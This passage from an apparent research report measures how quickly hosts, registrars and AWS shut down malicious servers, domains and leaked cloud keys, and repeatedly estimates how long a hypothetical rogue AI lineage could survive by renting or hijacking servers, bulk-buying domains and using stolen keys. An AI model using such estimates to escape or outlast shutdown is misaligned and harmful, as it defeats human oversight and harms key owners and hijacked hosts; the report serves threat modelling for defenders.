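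| Contabo | 215 / 43 / 36 days | 346 / 85 / 45 days | 374 / 14 / 7 days |
| Virtualine | not listed | 511 / 67 / 24 days | 382 / 16 / 8 days |

These lifetimes assume that the live count is typical of its half-year, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, they change how some companies' records look. Spamhaus ranked DigitalOcean worst for live servers in late 2025, after a 30% rise. But the number of new servers there had risen by 165%, so the average server was probably disappearing about twice as fast as before. At Amazon and Microsoft, the live counts barely moved in early 2026 although far fewer new servers appeared, which suggests that the improvement of late 2025 did not last.

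A long server lifetime is evidence of a slow host, but a short one may mean only that the customer left early. Spamhaus regards Virtualine as a bulletproof host, meaning one that shelters criminals by ignoring complaints, yet its servers appear to have lasted only eight days in 2026. Stark Industries, another such host, is a more extreme case. Spamhaus counted 931 new command servers there in the first half of 2026, second only to DigitalOcean, but the company was not among the 20 networks with the most live servers, the last of which had 14. By the same calculation, its servers lasted less than three days. Its abuse desk is unlikely to have removed them that quickly. More probably, the operators moved on by themselves, or Spamhaus could no longer see the servers.

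Direct measurements of server lifetimes have the same limitation. The *2025 State of the Internet Report* (2025), from the internet-scanning company Censys, measured the lifetimes of servers running Cobalt Strike and Viper, two security-testing tools that criminals also use. The median was 5 days for Cobalt Strike and 18.5 for Viper. No lifetime exceeds 30 days, evidently because observation stopped there. At least a quarter of the Viper servers reached that limit, so the Viper mean of 17.4 days is too low. Censys suggests that Cobalt Strike servers are shorter-lived because defenders recognise the tool more readily and its users vary their behaviour more. If a rogue AI lineage ran on one server at a time, and each server lasted five days and took a day to replace, the lineage would still be running 83% of the time.

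Arnold expected command servers to move from the networks that had improved to Contabo, DigitalOcean and ColoCrossing, which had all worsened in late 2025. In the following half-year, the number of live command servers fell by 84% at Contabo and 56% at DigitalOcean, and ColoCrossing dropped out of the top 20. Abuse desks may have contributed to these declines, but Spamhaus also observed 30% fewer new command servers worldwide, so there were fewer to remove.

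### Hosts that ignore complaints by design

Some of the demand went to bulletproof hosts. Among the 20 networks where Spamhaus found the most new command servers, those it labels bulletproof accounted for about 8% of all new command servers in late 2025 and 14% in early 2026. The real share could be higher, because the list leaves out smaller networks. The labels are Spamhaus' own assessments. For instance, it describes Stark Industries as a company nominally registered in the UK and widely believed to work for and be controlled by people affiliated with Russia.

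Some hosts do not act on abuse reports, so the average response times of ordinary hosts do not apply to them. Their corporate structure can also make it hard to find out who is responsible. The number of command servers that appeared to be in the Seychelles rose from 167 to 647 during 2025, and Spamhaus traced the increase to hosts that used offshore shell companies while working from places such as Hong Kong and the US.

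Arnold believes that most of the remaining bulletproof hosts keep their machines in Western countries, where the police can reach them. On 12 November 2025 the Dutch police took down CrazyRDP, whose front company had supplied 279 of the new command servers in that half-year. Shutting down a server at such a host can take as long as a criminal investigation.

Other networks can block bulletproof hosts without waiting for the police. Spamhaus puts these hosts on a list of networks whose traffic it says others should refuse. Blocking can take effect quickly, but only on networks that use the list. A rogue AI lineage on a bulletproof host would lose contact with those networks, but its server would keep running.

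### Do better reports get faster results?

Hosts and website owners who read abuse reports respond to some kinds more than others, and researchers have tested this in controlled experiments. Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, used malware reports that the public had sent to the non-profit StopBadware over two months in late 2011. They sent detailed notices about some of the sites, minimal notices about others and none about the rest. After one day, 32% of the sites in the detailed group were clean, compared with 13% of those without a notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%.

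Detailed notices sped up cleanup almost entirely on the first day. The share of sites cleaned was 19 percentage points higher with a detailed notice than without one after one day, and 17 points higher after 16 days. Among sites still infected after the first day, 44% of those with a detailed notice were clean by day 16, compared with 37% of those without. Minimal notices did about as well as none, so a report helped only if it described the compromise. A second notice from another source did not help.

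*Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* found no evidence that abuse reports worked better when they came from a more reputable sender. The researchers reported websites infected by the Asprox botnet under the names of an unknown individual, a university and an established anti-malware organisation. Detailed reports again increased clean-up.

Vulnerability notices, unlike malware reports, may be sent before any harm has occurred. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) notified thousands of parties about exposed industrial control systems, gaps in firewalls and machines that attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic. They varied the recipient, the amount of detail and the language, and compared the notified systems with a control group over several weeks. The most effective notices were detailed messages sent directly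 to a network's registered contact rather than through national computer emergency teams. Even so, most recipients did nothing, many of the others fixed only part of the problem, and repeat messages did not help.

Larger studies without random assignment found similar results. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) examined 760,935 hijackings that Google detected between July 2014 and June 2015. Direct contact with the site's administrator was associated with a more than 50% higher likelihood of clean-up and infections at least 62% shorter. Administrators whom Google can contact directly are probably more attentive than others, which would explain some of the difference. More than 12% of the cleaned sites were attacked again within 30 days, usually a sign that the owner had removed the malware without fixing the original weakness. *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data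 with Web Hosting Providers* (Vasek, Weeden and Moore, 2016) studied the effect of StopBadware giving hosts lists of malware addresses in bulk. The hosts cleaned the listed addresses sooner, but there was little evidence that the lists made them faster in general.

In the most recent experiment, Hennig and colleagues notified the owners of 581 hijacked German websites between April 2022 and November 2023 and left 205 others without a notice. Their system checked every six hours for 56 days whether each site still redirected visitors to fraudulent shops. Owners who had not reacted after two weeks received a reminder. The notices came from a university, two hosting companies and Germany's federal computer emergency team, and each sender used three versions of the text: a neutral one, one about technical consequences such as suspension, and one about damage to reputation.

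Only 42% of the notified sites were clean after eight weeks. The mean time to repair was 40 to 42 days depending on who sent the notice, and 52 days without a notice. Neither the sender nor the wording made a significant difference. These means count every unrepaired site as 56 days, so owners who acted took much less than 40 days on average, perhaps around 18 if the repair rate was the same in the smaller group of sites that the researchers could time. The assignment was not fully random, because the hosts notified their own customers, and schools and hospitals always received a notice.

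A threat of suspension did not increase repairs, even when it came from the host, which could carry it out. The repair rate was lower among threatened customers than among the hosts' other customers, although the difference was not significant. The monitoring system counted a suspended site as repaired, so prompt suspensions would have raised the rate among threatened customers. Perhaps the hosts seldom carried out the threat within eight weeks.

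Eight weeks after the first notice, the researchers telephoned owners who had not acted and interviewed 42 of them. Fourteen did not know of the notice or could not remember it, 11 had read it but taken it for spam, and nine did not think the problem important enough to deal with at once. *Didn't You Hear Me?* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2018) had already reported the same obstacles in an experiment with more than 24,000 domains. Letters, phone calls and social media got a slightly better response in that experiment, but not enough to justify the effort.

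Restricting a customer's connection gets a better response than emailing them. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, worked with an internet provider that had 1,688 home customers running services open to misuse. The provider quarantined some of them, restricting their connection until they dealt with the problem, and only emailed others. The problem was resolved for 87% of quarantined customers, 76% of emailed customers, and more than half of those nobody contacted, because many of the services would have disappeared anyway. Quarantined customers could release themselves, so the restriction worked mainly by making the message impossible to overlook.

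All these experiments involved people who did not want to host an attacker. A rogue AI lineage that had hijacked a company's server would be dealing with that sort of owner, and could often have weeks before the owner acted. If it rented the server, the host could disconnect it without persuading anyone, but none of the experiments measured how long hosts take to do that.

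## How quickly are malicious domain names suspended?

The DNS Research Federation found that in early 2025, registrars and registries disabled about 20% of reported phishing and malware domains within a day and about 55% within a week. Other published figures for suspension time range from under ten hours to several months, mainly because the sources count different domains and start timing at different points.

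### Who can switch off a domain

The registrar that sold a domain name, or the registry that runs its ending (such as .com), suspends the name by placing a hold on it. The hold removes the name from the registry's master list, so computers can no longer use it to find the server. The server keeps running until its host or owner shuts it down.

ICANN decides which generic domain endings, such as .com and .top, exist. It awards each one to a registry and accredits the registrars that sell names under it. Its policies do not govern country endings such as .de in the same way. According to the consultancy Interisle (2026), generic endings account for 63% of all domains and about 82% of those on security blocklists, so nearly a fifth of blocklisted domains are outside this system.

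Until 2024, registrars often read their ICANN contracts as requiring them to acknowledge abuse reports but not act on them, according to CircleID's *Mitigating DNS Abuse and Safeguarding the Internet* (2023). Amendments in force since 5 April 2024 require registrars and registries to act on well-evidenced abuse, according to ICANN's *New Report* (2024). A registrar with "actionable evidence" must "promptly" take the steps reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt the abuse.

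The contract does not define "promptly" in hours. It does set a 24-hour limit for reviewing "well-founded reports of Illegal Activity", but CircleID's *The Reporting Gap*, an opinion post by a cybersecurity student, points out that the 24 hours start only when a law enforcement agency contacts the registrar. In its statistics, ICANN also lists the clause under complaints from the police and other authorities. The DNS Research Federation treats 24 hours as the general standard and calls slower averages non-compliant, which goes further than the wording it quotes.

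The duty to act covers malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (diverting visitors from a real site to a fake one) and spam that delivers any of these, according to ICANN's *Preliminary Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025). A rogue AI lineage that broke into other machines would probably fall under this definition. A lineage that only rented servers and used a domain to let its copies communicate might not, in which case a registrar could leave the domain active without breaching these clauses.

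ICANN's enforcement is small compared with the number of malicious domains. In its first two years of DNS abuse enforcement, it opened nearly 530 investigations, which contributed to action against more than 25,000 domains, according to a summary by the registrar NiceNIC, *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026). Interisle found that 8.5 million of the domains created in 2025 were on blocklists. In the year to May 2026, ICANN received about 1,200 abuse complaints a month against registrars and sent a first notice in about 17 phishing cases a month (ICANN, 2026). It rejected most of the other phishing complaints because the domain was already suspended or the sender had not shown that they had first reported it to the registrar or registry.

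*The Reporting Gap* concludes that ICANN closed roughly a quarter of its investigations without the abuse being stopped. That share probably overstates the failures. In 22% of the phishing cases that ICANN resolved in the year to May 2026, the stated reason was that the registrar had no actionable evidence, and some of those domains may have been harmless.

ICANN has also proposed measuring how long reported domains stay up. Under its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), it would review selected registrars and registries and check whether that time falls over the next two quarters. It would decide how large the fall must be only after establishing a baseline.

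### The DNS Research Federation's study

The federation collected an average of 10,000 phishing and malware reports a day from five blocklists between September 2024 and May 2025. It left out spam. It also left out link shorteners and services that give each customer a subdomain, because it wanted to measure only registrars and registries.

The measurement starts when a malicious address appears on a blocklist and ends when the domain stops working. That can happen because the registrar puts the domain on hold, removes its name servers or deletes it, because the registry puts it on hold, or because the registration expires. The federation checks each report on the day it arrives and again after 1, 3, 7, 14, 30, 60, 90 and 365 days.

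It has published results from this system three times. The DNS Research Federation's *Abuse Mitigation* gave the first, from November 2024, and its *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up?* (2025) gave the second. The table shows the change from the start to the end of each period.

| Period covered | Disabled within 24 hours | Disabled within 7 days | Mean time, where disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
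| September–October 2024, all reports | 3% to just under 10% | | |
| September 2024–March 2025 | 11% to 22% | 18% to 48% | 8 days |
| September 2024–May 2025 | 13% to 20% | 20% to 55% | 9 days |

The first row includes subdomain services, so it is not directly comparable with the others. The last two rows cover mostly the same months, and the small differences between them suggest that each percentage is uncertain by a few points.

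Most of the improvement was in reports dealt with between 24 hours and seven days, whose share rose from 7% to 35%. The share dealt with in the first 24 hours rose by seven points. By early 2025, more than half of the reports had led to a suspension within a week, so the median time to suspension across all reports was under seven days. The mean of nine days leaves out domains that nobody had disabled.

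The federation considers it too early to credit the new contract terms. Part of the rise may come from a single registry, the operator of .top. That ending accounted for 22% of blocklisted domains in Interisle's 2025 data, and the federation lists it among the most improved. ICANN had sent the operator a notice of breach, and the operator had cured the breach by June 2025, according to ICANN's *Responses to the GNSO Council DNS Abuse Small Team* (2025).

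Three choices in the method affect the results. One is that the federation counts a domain again each day that a new report arrives, so domains that stay up despite repeated reports lower the rate of suspension within a day. Suppose nine domains each receive one report and go down within a day, while a tenth receives a report on each of 11 successive days and goes down within a day of the last. Nine of the ten domains went down within a day of their first report, but the federation would count only 10 of 20 reports as dealt with in that time.

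It also ignores action by hosting companies. If a host deletes a phishing page and the registrar then sees no reason to suspend the empty domain, the federation records a failure, which again makes defenders look slower than they were.

Counting expired domains as suspended has the opposite effect. Criminals rarely renew their domains, so a domain that nobody acted against can eventually be counted as suspended by its registrar. This may partly explain why registries carried out 64% of the suspensions within a day and 54% of those within a week, but registrars led by day 90, with 56%.

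Registries responded to phishing faster than registrars, in 8.6 days against 9.6, but registrars responded to malware in an average of 4.3 days, against 16.3 for registries. The federation's general statement that registries respond more quickly therefore does not hold for malware. The malware figures are probably more relevant to a domain that an intruder uses to control machines, although the federation does not say how many cases they include.

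### Figures from ten hours to several months

The NetBeacon Institute, which the operator of .org created to study domain abuse, finds that defenders deal with 80–90% of malicious domains, according to the federation. The institute's measure allows 30 days for action, counts each domain once a month and includes action by hosts. *Measuring & Attributing Disruption* (Bunton, 2026) describes checks that settle at one every 12 hours and continue for 30 days. NetBeacon also has a stricter system that runs for seven days and checks only for changes to the domain itself. Counting late action and removed content raises the rates by about 30%, so the definition explains a good part of the gap.

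The wider definition introduces other errors. Bunton notes that when a site denies a visitor access, the host may have suspended it, or the site may be blocking visitors from that location. NetBeacon said in 2024 that its monthly reports included median times to mitigation. In June 2026, Bunton listed publishing such medians as a next step, apparently for individual registrars.

Companies that remove phishing sites for paying clients report much shorter times. Axur (2025), one such company, reports a median uptime of 9.76 hours and a success rate of 98.79%. It removed 44,000 phishing sites in 2025. It contacts both the host and the registrar, so a site goes down as soon as either one acts.

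Axur does not define when uptime begins, though it may count from when its own software finds the page. It detected about 70,000 phishing pages in 2025, but its success rate implies that it tried to remove only about 44,500. The rest may have disappeared on their own, or clients may not have asked for their removal. Axur's median therefore describes pages that a specialist worked to remove, probably on behalf of the company being imitated. Nobody would pursue a rogue AI lineage's domain in the same way unless its activity had a victim who noticed.

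The slowest removals can account for much of the exposure to phishing. In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (2007), Moore and Clayton found that ordinary phishing sites lasted a median of about 20 hours but a mean of about 62. The removal times fitted a lognormal distribution, in which most cases end early and a few last very long. With that median and mean, about 8% of sites would outlast a week, and they would account for just over half of all the hours that phishing sites were online. A small number of the sites Axur measured could likewise have stayed up for weeks, which its median would not show.

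Registrars also publish their own response times. NiceNIC (2026) reported an average of 2.0 days for April 2026, up from 1.7 in March. It had received 28,176 complaints about 10,314 domains and suspended 79.1% of those domains. It does not explain whether a "response" is a suspension or just a reply to the complaint, and it presumably measures the time from when a complaint arrives.

Even if NiceNIC does suspend domains within two days, criminals have kept buying them there. Interisle found that 87.6% of the generic domains that customers registered through NiceNIC in 2025 were later blocklisted as malicious, the highest share at any registrar with at least 10,000 such domains. That is about 13,000 new malicious domains a month.

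At the other extreme, *Registrar Accountability*, from the volunteer project PhishDestroy, gives times for 27 of the entries ranked 31 to 60, and 20 of those average four weeks or more. The project counts any domain that goes offline, so an expired registration or an abandoned site can add months to the average. It calls the figure a median in its explanation and an average in the table.

Some of PhishDestroy's takedown times cannot be right. Two are negative, which would mean the site went down before PhishDestroy detected it. The Japanese registrar GMO appears under two names, with an average of 172 days under one and seven hours under the other. These times are too unreliable to use, but PhishDestroy's counts show that many phishing domains survive, with 32,438 listed as still live and 84,109 as taken down.

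| Source | What it counts | Start of the clock | End of the clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS Research Federation | Phishing and malware reports | Blocklist entry | Domain disabled or expired | 20% in a day, 55% in a week |
| NetBeacon Institute | Phishing and malware domains | Entry on an abuse list | Any apparent action, including by a host | 80–90% in 30 days |
| Axur | Phishing sites it worked to remove | Undefined, perhaps detection | Site offline | Median 9.76 hours |
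| NiceNIC | Domains in complaints to one registrar | Undefined, perhaps the complaint | Undefined "response" | Mean 2.0 days |
| PhishDestroy | Phishing domains it tracks | Its own detection | Site offline for any reason | Mostly weeks or months |

None of these measurements includes the time before anyone notices a domain. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) gives some idea of how long that is. It covers 1.52 million domains that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that checks addresses with many security products. At least five products had flagged each domain. Among the domains that attackers had apparently registered themselves, the median age at first detection was 60 days. Only 7.4% were detected within a day of registration and 29.9% within a week.

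Some of those 60 days may be idle time, because Interisle explains that some criminals leave new domains unused for months while security products still treat them as suspicious. The split between idle time and undetected use is unknown, but a few more days for suspension add little to the total for a typical domain.

### What a replacement costs

The federation, citing earlier research, reports that malicious domains are used for an average of four to six hours, which means many suspensions come after the attacker has stopped using the domain. A rogue AI lineage that used a domain to coordinate its copies would probably try to keep it longer, but it could buy replacements from the same market as criminals.

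Interisle found that by 18 May 2026, blocklists included 8.5 million of the 85 million generic domains created in 2025. It estimates that criminals bought as many as 16.8 million, including domains it expects to be listed later and others the lists miss. That estimate depends on extrapolating from an ICANN study of domains registered in batches. One objection to relying on blocklists, raised in an ICANN mailing-list exchange involving Farzaneh (2026), is that an entry is hearsay rather than proof of misuse. Interisle's sponsors include Meta and several anti-abuse organisations, though it says they did not influence the findings.

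Some generic domains sell for as little as 49 US cents for the first year. In late 2025, GMO was selling .bond domains for about 75 cents. On 25 November, buyers registered 10,848 of them through GMO in five hours and 19 minutes. All had meaningless names, and all later appeared on blocklists. Interisle reports a rate of 106 a minute, but its own start and end times imply about 34. At the advertised price, the batch cost about $8,100.

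If defenders suspended each of a lineage's domains after ten hours, roughly Axur's median, the lineage would need 876 domains a year to have one working at all times. These would cost $657 at 75 cents each. The lineage would still need a way to pay and a registrar willing to keep selling to it. Interisle infers that criminals mostly pay registrars with real money, because far fewer domains are cancelled within the refund period than would be if criminals were using stolen credit cards.

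Identity checks come too late to prevent this. According to GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026), registrars have 15 days to verify a new customer's contact details, and the governments advising ICANN want it to re-examine that limit. A customer can use and discard a domain well before the 15 days are up.

Attackers also buy domains in bulk, so they already have spares when one is suspended. Interisle estimates that 88% of the malicious domains from 2025 were registered in batches of at least ten, through one registrar and with no more than ten minutes between consecutive names. Mashood and Nabeel give a similar figure, 77.9%, but they count any five malicious domains from the same registrar on the same date as a batch. Five unrelated customers would meet that test at a registrar with hundreds of malicious registrations a day, so Interisle's stricter rule gives better evidence of bulk buying.

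Suspensions often miss other domains registered in the same batch. Interisle took the blocklisted names under three domain endings and looked for others that were registered within minutes of them and had the same registrar, hosting and naming pattern. It then checked how many names in each group had disappeared from the registry's list.

| Ending | Domains on blocklists | Share removed | Related domains not on blocklists | Share removed |
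|---|---|---|---|---|
| .loan | 76,892 | 7.2% | about 31,800 | 0% |
| .pink | 19,419 | 16.3% | about 8,800 | 0% |
| .gift | 528 | 9% | 332 | 0% |

The .pink and .gift figures count removals up to September 2025, and the .loan figure counts removals in each domain's first year. All three rates are far below the federation's rate of 55% within a week. Interisle chose .loan and .pink because they had grown unusually fast, so they are not typical. Most of the domains belonged to FUNNULL, a company that supplies infrastructure to online criminals, including investment fraudsters and illegal gambling sites. Such sites may not meet ICANN's definition of abuse, whereas the federation counted only phishing and malware.

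The US government imposed sanctions on FUNNULL on 29 May 2025, and the FBI published a list of more than 332,000 domains on FUNNULL's infrastructure. Only 56.6% of those domains ever appeared on the blocklists that Interisle follows. Most of FUNNULL's .loan domains stayed active after the sanctions, and it registered thousands more, some through American registrars. Defenders usually remove domains in response to individual reports, except in police operations that seize many at once, and domains that no blocklist has found don't get reported.

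A proposal before ICANN would require registrars to investigate a customer's other domains after a complaint about one of them. The proposal was at an early stage in June 2026 and not binding, according to webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026). Registrars are well placed to do this because they can see payment details and internet addresses that outsiders cannot. But each registrar would check only its own customers, and FUNNULL bought its domains through several registrars.

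## How fast are leaked cloud credentials used, and how fast are they contained?

When a key to an Amazon cloud account appears on the code-sharing site GitHub, strangers usually try it within minutes. On most other sites they take hours or days. Amazon has often restricted such keys within a minute or two, although a 2026 test found delays of several hours. Amazon leaves it to the owners to cancel the keys, and many never do. An intruder who has lost a server can use a working key to get new ones at the key owner's expense.

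### What a cloud access key is

Programs that use a cloud service have to log in without a person typing a password. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), many of them use an access key, which consists of an identifier and a matching secret. Tenable's *Reducing the Risk from Misused AWS IAM User Access Keys* explains that anyone holding an active key can log in as its user and do whatever that user may do. The key doesn't expire, but its owner can delete it, or deactivate it and switch it back on later. Each user can have two keys, so an owner can start using a replacement before retiring the old one.

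Most leaks are accidents. A programmer writes a key into a program for convenience and later publishes the code. Deleting the file does not remove the key, because code-sharing sites keep earlier versions. All the timed experiments below used AWS keys, so they don't show how quickly Microsoft or Google react.

### Timing the first use with a honeytoken

A honeytoken is a decoy credential, planted to record when someone first uses it. *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, by Bourke and Grzelak, describes a system they built at the software company Atlassian. They created real AWS keys and denied them permission for every action. Anyone who tried a key got an error message, and AWS logged the time and IP address.

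In 2018, researchers published a decoy key, or honeytoken, every half hour for about a week on two kinds of site. On a code-hosting site, people tried 82% of the keys, always 30 minutes after publication, give or take 15 seconds. The site's search function probably took that long to show new files. On a text-sharing site, page views suggested that visitors had copied each key within minutes, but they tried only 9% of the keys, 12 to 48 hours later. Honeytokens record when someone first tries a key, which can be hours after someone copied it.

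The first person to try a key may also be harmless. For *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys* (2024), Pack put a decoy key on GitHub and received many alerts within minutes, almost all caused by one company. He later identified it in The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 4.6.24* (2024) as GitGuardian, which searches public code for leaked credentials. Counting such companies makes criminals look faster than they are. But some criminals recognise decoy keys and leave them alone. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an intruder can easily trace a decoy key to the account that issued it. These experiments therefore probably miss the most careful criminals.

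### Minutes on GitHub, days elsewhere

Two experiments in 2024 compared how quickly keys were used after being published in many different places. Clutch Security's results come from Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024), which does not give the number of keys. Cybenari's come from tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, and ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds*. The table gives the time from publication to first use, and a blank means no result was reported.

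| Where the key was | Clutch | Cybenari |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | A few minutes | 127 seconds |
| Docker Hub (packaged software) | A few minutes | |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Several hours | 119 seconds |
| Pastebin (shared text) | Several hours | About 1 hour |
| Postman Community (developer forum) | Several hours | |
| GitLab, Crates.io, public GitHub Gists, JSFiddle, Stack Overflow, Reddit, Quora | 1 to 5 days | |
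| A web server | | About 2 days |
| npm (JavaScript packages) | Not used | Under 60 seconds |
| Private GitHub Gists | Not used | |

The results for GitHub agree well, and older tests support them. In Security Magazine's *Vulnerable information is discovered within minutes by cybercriminals* (2023), Orca Security reported that attackers found exposed keys in as little as two minutes. The results for npm contradict each other, and those for PyPI differ by hours. With only one or a few keys in each place, the outcome can depend on whether a single automated scanner happens to be running. The figures for the less popular sites are best taken as rough orders of magnitude.

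Truffle Security's *How long does it take for a leaked AWS key on GitHub* reports that automated scanners found a planted key within 47 seconds, and that the first attempt to use it came within four minutes, from an address in Eastern Europe. The summary does not explain how Truffle, which sells software that searches for leaked credentials, timed the discovery. A honeytoken alone cannot do that, so the four-minute figure is more reliable. Truffle's *Leaked and Still Live* compares GitHub with smaller competitors. Keys on GitHub received 43 attempts to use them in the first hour and keys on GitLab received two, while keys on Bitbucket received none in 48 hours. Truffle attributes the difference to GitHub's live feed of newly published code, which scanners check every few minutes.

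Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public* (2026) has the clearest design of the recent tests. Codatus put 75 keys into 75 private GitHub repositories (stores of a project's files) and made each repository public for a fixed time between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The earliest outside use of a key came after six minutes, and most first visits came at around eight. Nobody outside reached the 15 keys that were public for only 60 seconds.

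Outsiders tried the keys 139 times, but 126 of those attempts came from one operation that only checked, repeatedly, whether the keys worked. Another eight came from a scanner, and the other five came from a single machine that went on to examine the account. These three parties tried keys from 32, eight and two repositories, so at least 33 of the 75 keys saw no outside use. The six- and eight-minute figures cover only the keys that someone tried.

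### The 30-to-105-second figures

In May 2026, headlines began to report a much shorter time of 90 seconds. The figure comes from CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026). CyberDesserts ran a server that looked like part of a company's AI systems, placed decoy AWS keys in its configuration files and watched for five days. It timed from when an intruder read the file, whereas the other experiments timed from publication.

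In six cases, intruders first used the key 30 to 105 seconds after reading it, four of them in under 90 seconds. A seventh took 37 minutes, probably because the intruder processed stolen keys in batches. No intruder took a key until the second day of observation, so the delay measured from exposure would probably have been most of a day or longer. That fits the two days Cybenari recorded for a web server and the three days Pack recorded for a key he hid in the source code of a shopping site.

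The sample is also smaller than it looks. CyberDesserts describes six independent operations, but three of the fast cases ended with the same group of machines, which it believes had a single operator. Few intruders acted at all, and even among visitors who looked specifically for AWS keys, only 22% went on to use one. The experiment does show convincingly that intruders automate the step from stealing a key to trying it, since in several cases one machine copied the key and another used it less than two minutes later.

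Attempts to use a leaked key continue after the leak is removed, and only cancelling the key stops them. Intruders were still trying one key 17 hours after CyberDesserts had shut the server down, and 38 of the 139 attempts Codatus recorded came after the repository was private again.

The first attempt to use a leaked credential does little damage by itself, so the time until an intruder does something harmful matters more to defenders. Qualys' *The Sub-10-Minute Cloud Takeover* (2026) describes a campaign that Amazon observed in November 2025, in which criminals used stolen credentials to start mining cryptocurrency on victims' accounts within ten minutes of getting in. CyberDesserts notes that AWS typically delivers activity logs 5 to 15 minutes after an event, so an owner who relies on them would often notice too late.

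### How soon AWS reacts

AWS can learn of a leaked key without an abuse report, because GitHub scans public code for anything that resembles a credential and passes suspected AWS keys to AWS. If a key is real, AWS writes to its owner and quarantines the user it belongs to. AWS was already alerting owners by 2019, when adamj.eu's *What Happened When One of My AWS Keys Was Leaked* described a call from AWS within minutes of a key's accidental publication.

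Several people have since leaked keys on purpose and written down the times. The table sets out four such tests.

| Test | How the key became public | Quarantine | First outside use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hercz, March 2023 | Uploaded to a public GitHub repository | 67 seconds | 80 seconds |
| ramimac.me, April 2024 | Uploaded to GitLab with scanning off | None in a week | None in a week |
| ramimac.me, April 2024 | Uploaded to GitLab with scanning on | 22 seconds | None reported |
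| Codatus, 2026 | Private GitHub repository made public | 4.5 to 9 hours | 6 minutes at the earliest |

In *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*, Hercz received AWS's email just under two minutes after uploading the key. AWS was 13 seconds faster than the intruder, but Hercz explains that a quarantine takes a short time to spread through AWS's systems, and the intruder's requests still reached his account. They failed because he had given the test user almost no permissions, so the test does not show whether the quarantine would have stopped them.

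ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) shows how much the reaction depends on the site. GitLab's scanning is off by default, and the automatic response belongs to its most expensive plan. The author used a free trial of that plan for the 22-second result. With GitLab's default settings, AWS did nothing for a week.

Codatus' delays are the most recent and the most worrying, because they are hundreds of times longer than Hercz's. Codatus could see only the quarantine itself, so either AWS or GitHub may have been slow. Codatus writes that GitHub reported each key the moment its repository became public, which would mean that AWS was slow, but GitHub may check newly uploaded files at once and take longer over the existing contents of a repository that has just become public. Codatus is also developing a paid service that warns customers when a repository becomes public, so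 it had an interest in a striking result. Until someone repeats both kinds of leak side by side, a minute or two is a fair estimate of how long it takes to quarantine a key freshly uploaded to GitHub. For other public leaks, quarantine could take hours or longer, or never happen.

### What a quarantine does

A quarantine is a policy that blocks the user from a fixed list of actions, such as starting new virtual machines and creating further keys. The key stays valid, so the owner's programs can still use it for anything not on the list. AWS says the aim is to limit fraud that leads to unauthorised charges "while not impacting the existing resources". *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (Clark, 2024) reports that AWS added about 29 actions to the list in October 2024. Several of them had been used in recent attacks, including some in which criminals ran up bills on AI models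 that AWS hosts.

Blocking new machines would hurt a rogue AI lineage, which would need them to run its copies. But AWS quarantines only keys it suspects have been compromised. If a lineage stole a key from a server it had broken into, as the intruders did in CyberDesserts' experiment, the key might never appear in public code. AWS would then not quarantine it unless suspicious activity exposed the theft or the owner noticed.

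### How long owners leave leaked keys active

*Leaked and Still Live* provides the best measurement of how owners react to leaked credentials of any kind. Truffle Security scanned GitLab and Bitbucket in autumn 2025, found more than 22,000 working credentials of 289 types and reported them to the users or the issuing companies. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. By comparison, about 13% of the actively attacked flaws in Qualys' patching data were still unpatched six months after CISA listed them. Credentials from abandoned hobby projects probably explain part of the difference.

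According to Truffle, 63.7% of the developers made no attempt to fix the leak. Others made a change that left the credential valid, most often overwriting the file. This happened in 33% of the repositories with live credentials. AWS keys on GitHub were about four times more likely to be cancelled than those on the other two sites. Truffle attributes this to GitHub's scanning partnerships, though the people who publish on GitHub may also be more attentive.

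Truffle Security's larger study of AWS keys alone, *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (August 2026), began with 64,024 different keys that had surfaced in public between August 2022 and August 2026. The researchers had complete credentials for 10,616 of them, and when they retested those on 10 August, 88% (9,308) still worked.

Some keys had been public for four years and others for a few weeks or less, so this percentage is not a survival rate for any particular length of time. It is also too high as an estimate for all leaked keys, because Truffle included only keys that worked when the scanners first found them, which left out keys that their owners had already cancelled. The takedown averages in earlier sections had the opposite bias, because they left out cases that nobody had dealt with.

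Truffle found that AWS had quarantined 929 of the 7,590 users whose keys still worked, or 12%. This doesn't establish that AWS missed most of the leaks, because the researchers could list the policies of only 1,157 users and may not have seen quarantines on the others. If all 929 were among those 1,157, AWS had quarantined about 80% of the users they could check. Truffle notes that quarantined users are over-represented in that group, so the share among all users is probably between 12% and 80%, and these data can't narrow it further.

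In the 929 cases, the key still worked after AWS had detected the leak, restricted the user and notified the owner. Of these users, 112 carried a version of the quarantine policy that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had left the keys active for about three years or more.

Truffle also checked whether owners had at least created a replacement key. Of the 2,903 users whose keys it could list, 398 (13.7%) had a newer key as well as the leaked one. Truffle concludes that the other owners never replaced theirs. The count leaves out owners who replaced a key and cancelled the old one, since their leaked key no longer works. Some of the newer keys may also have been created for another purpose, so the 13.7% is only weak evidence of attempted repairs.

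Most of these owners have little reason to check their accounts. Half of the accounts whose spending Truffle could read had spent three cents or less in July 2026, and the typical account was probably an abandoned experiment. Only 262 of the 2,754 accounts with readable budgets had any alert for unexpected spending. But 768 of the working keys gave full control of a company's account, and 50 accounts had spent more than $1,000 that month. Other credentials last just as long. GitGuardian reports in *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that 64% of the valid credentials it found in 2022 were still valid four years later.

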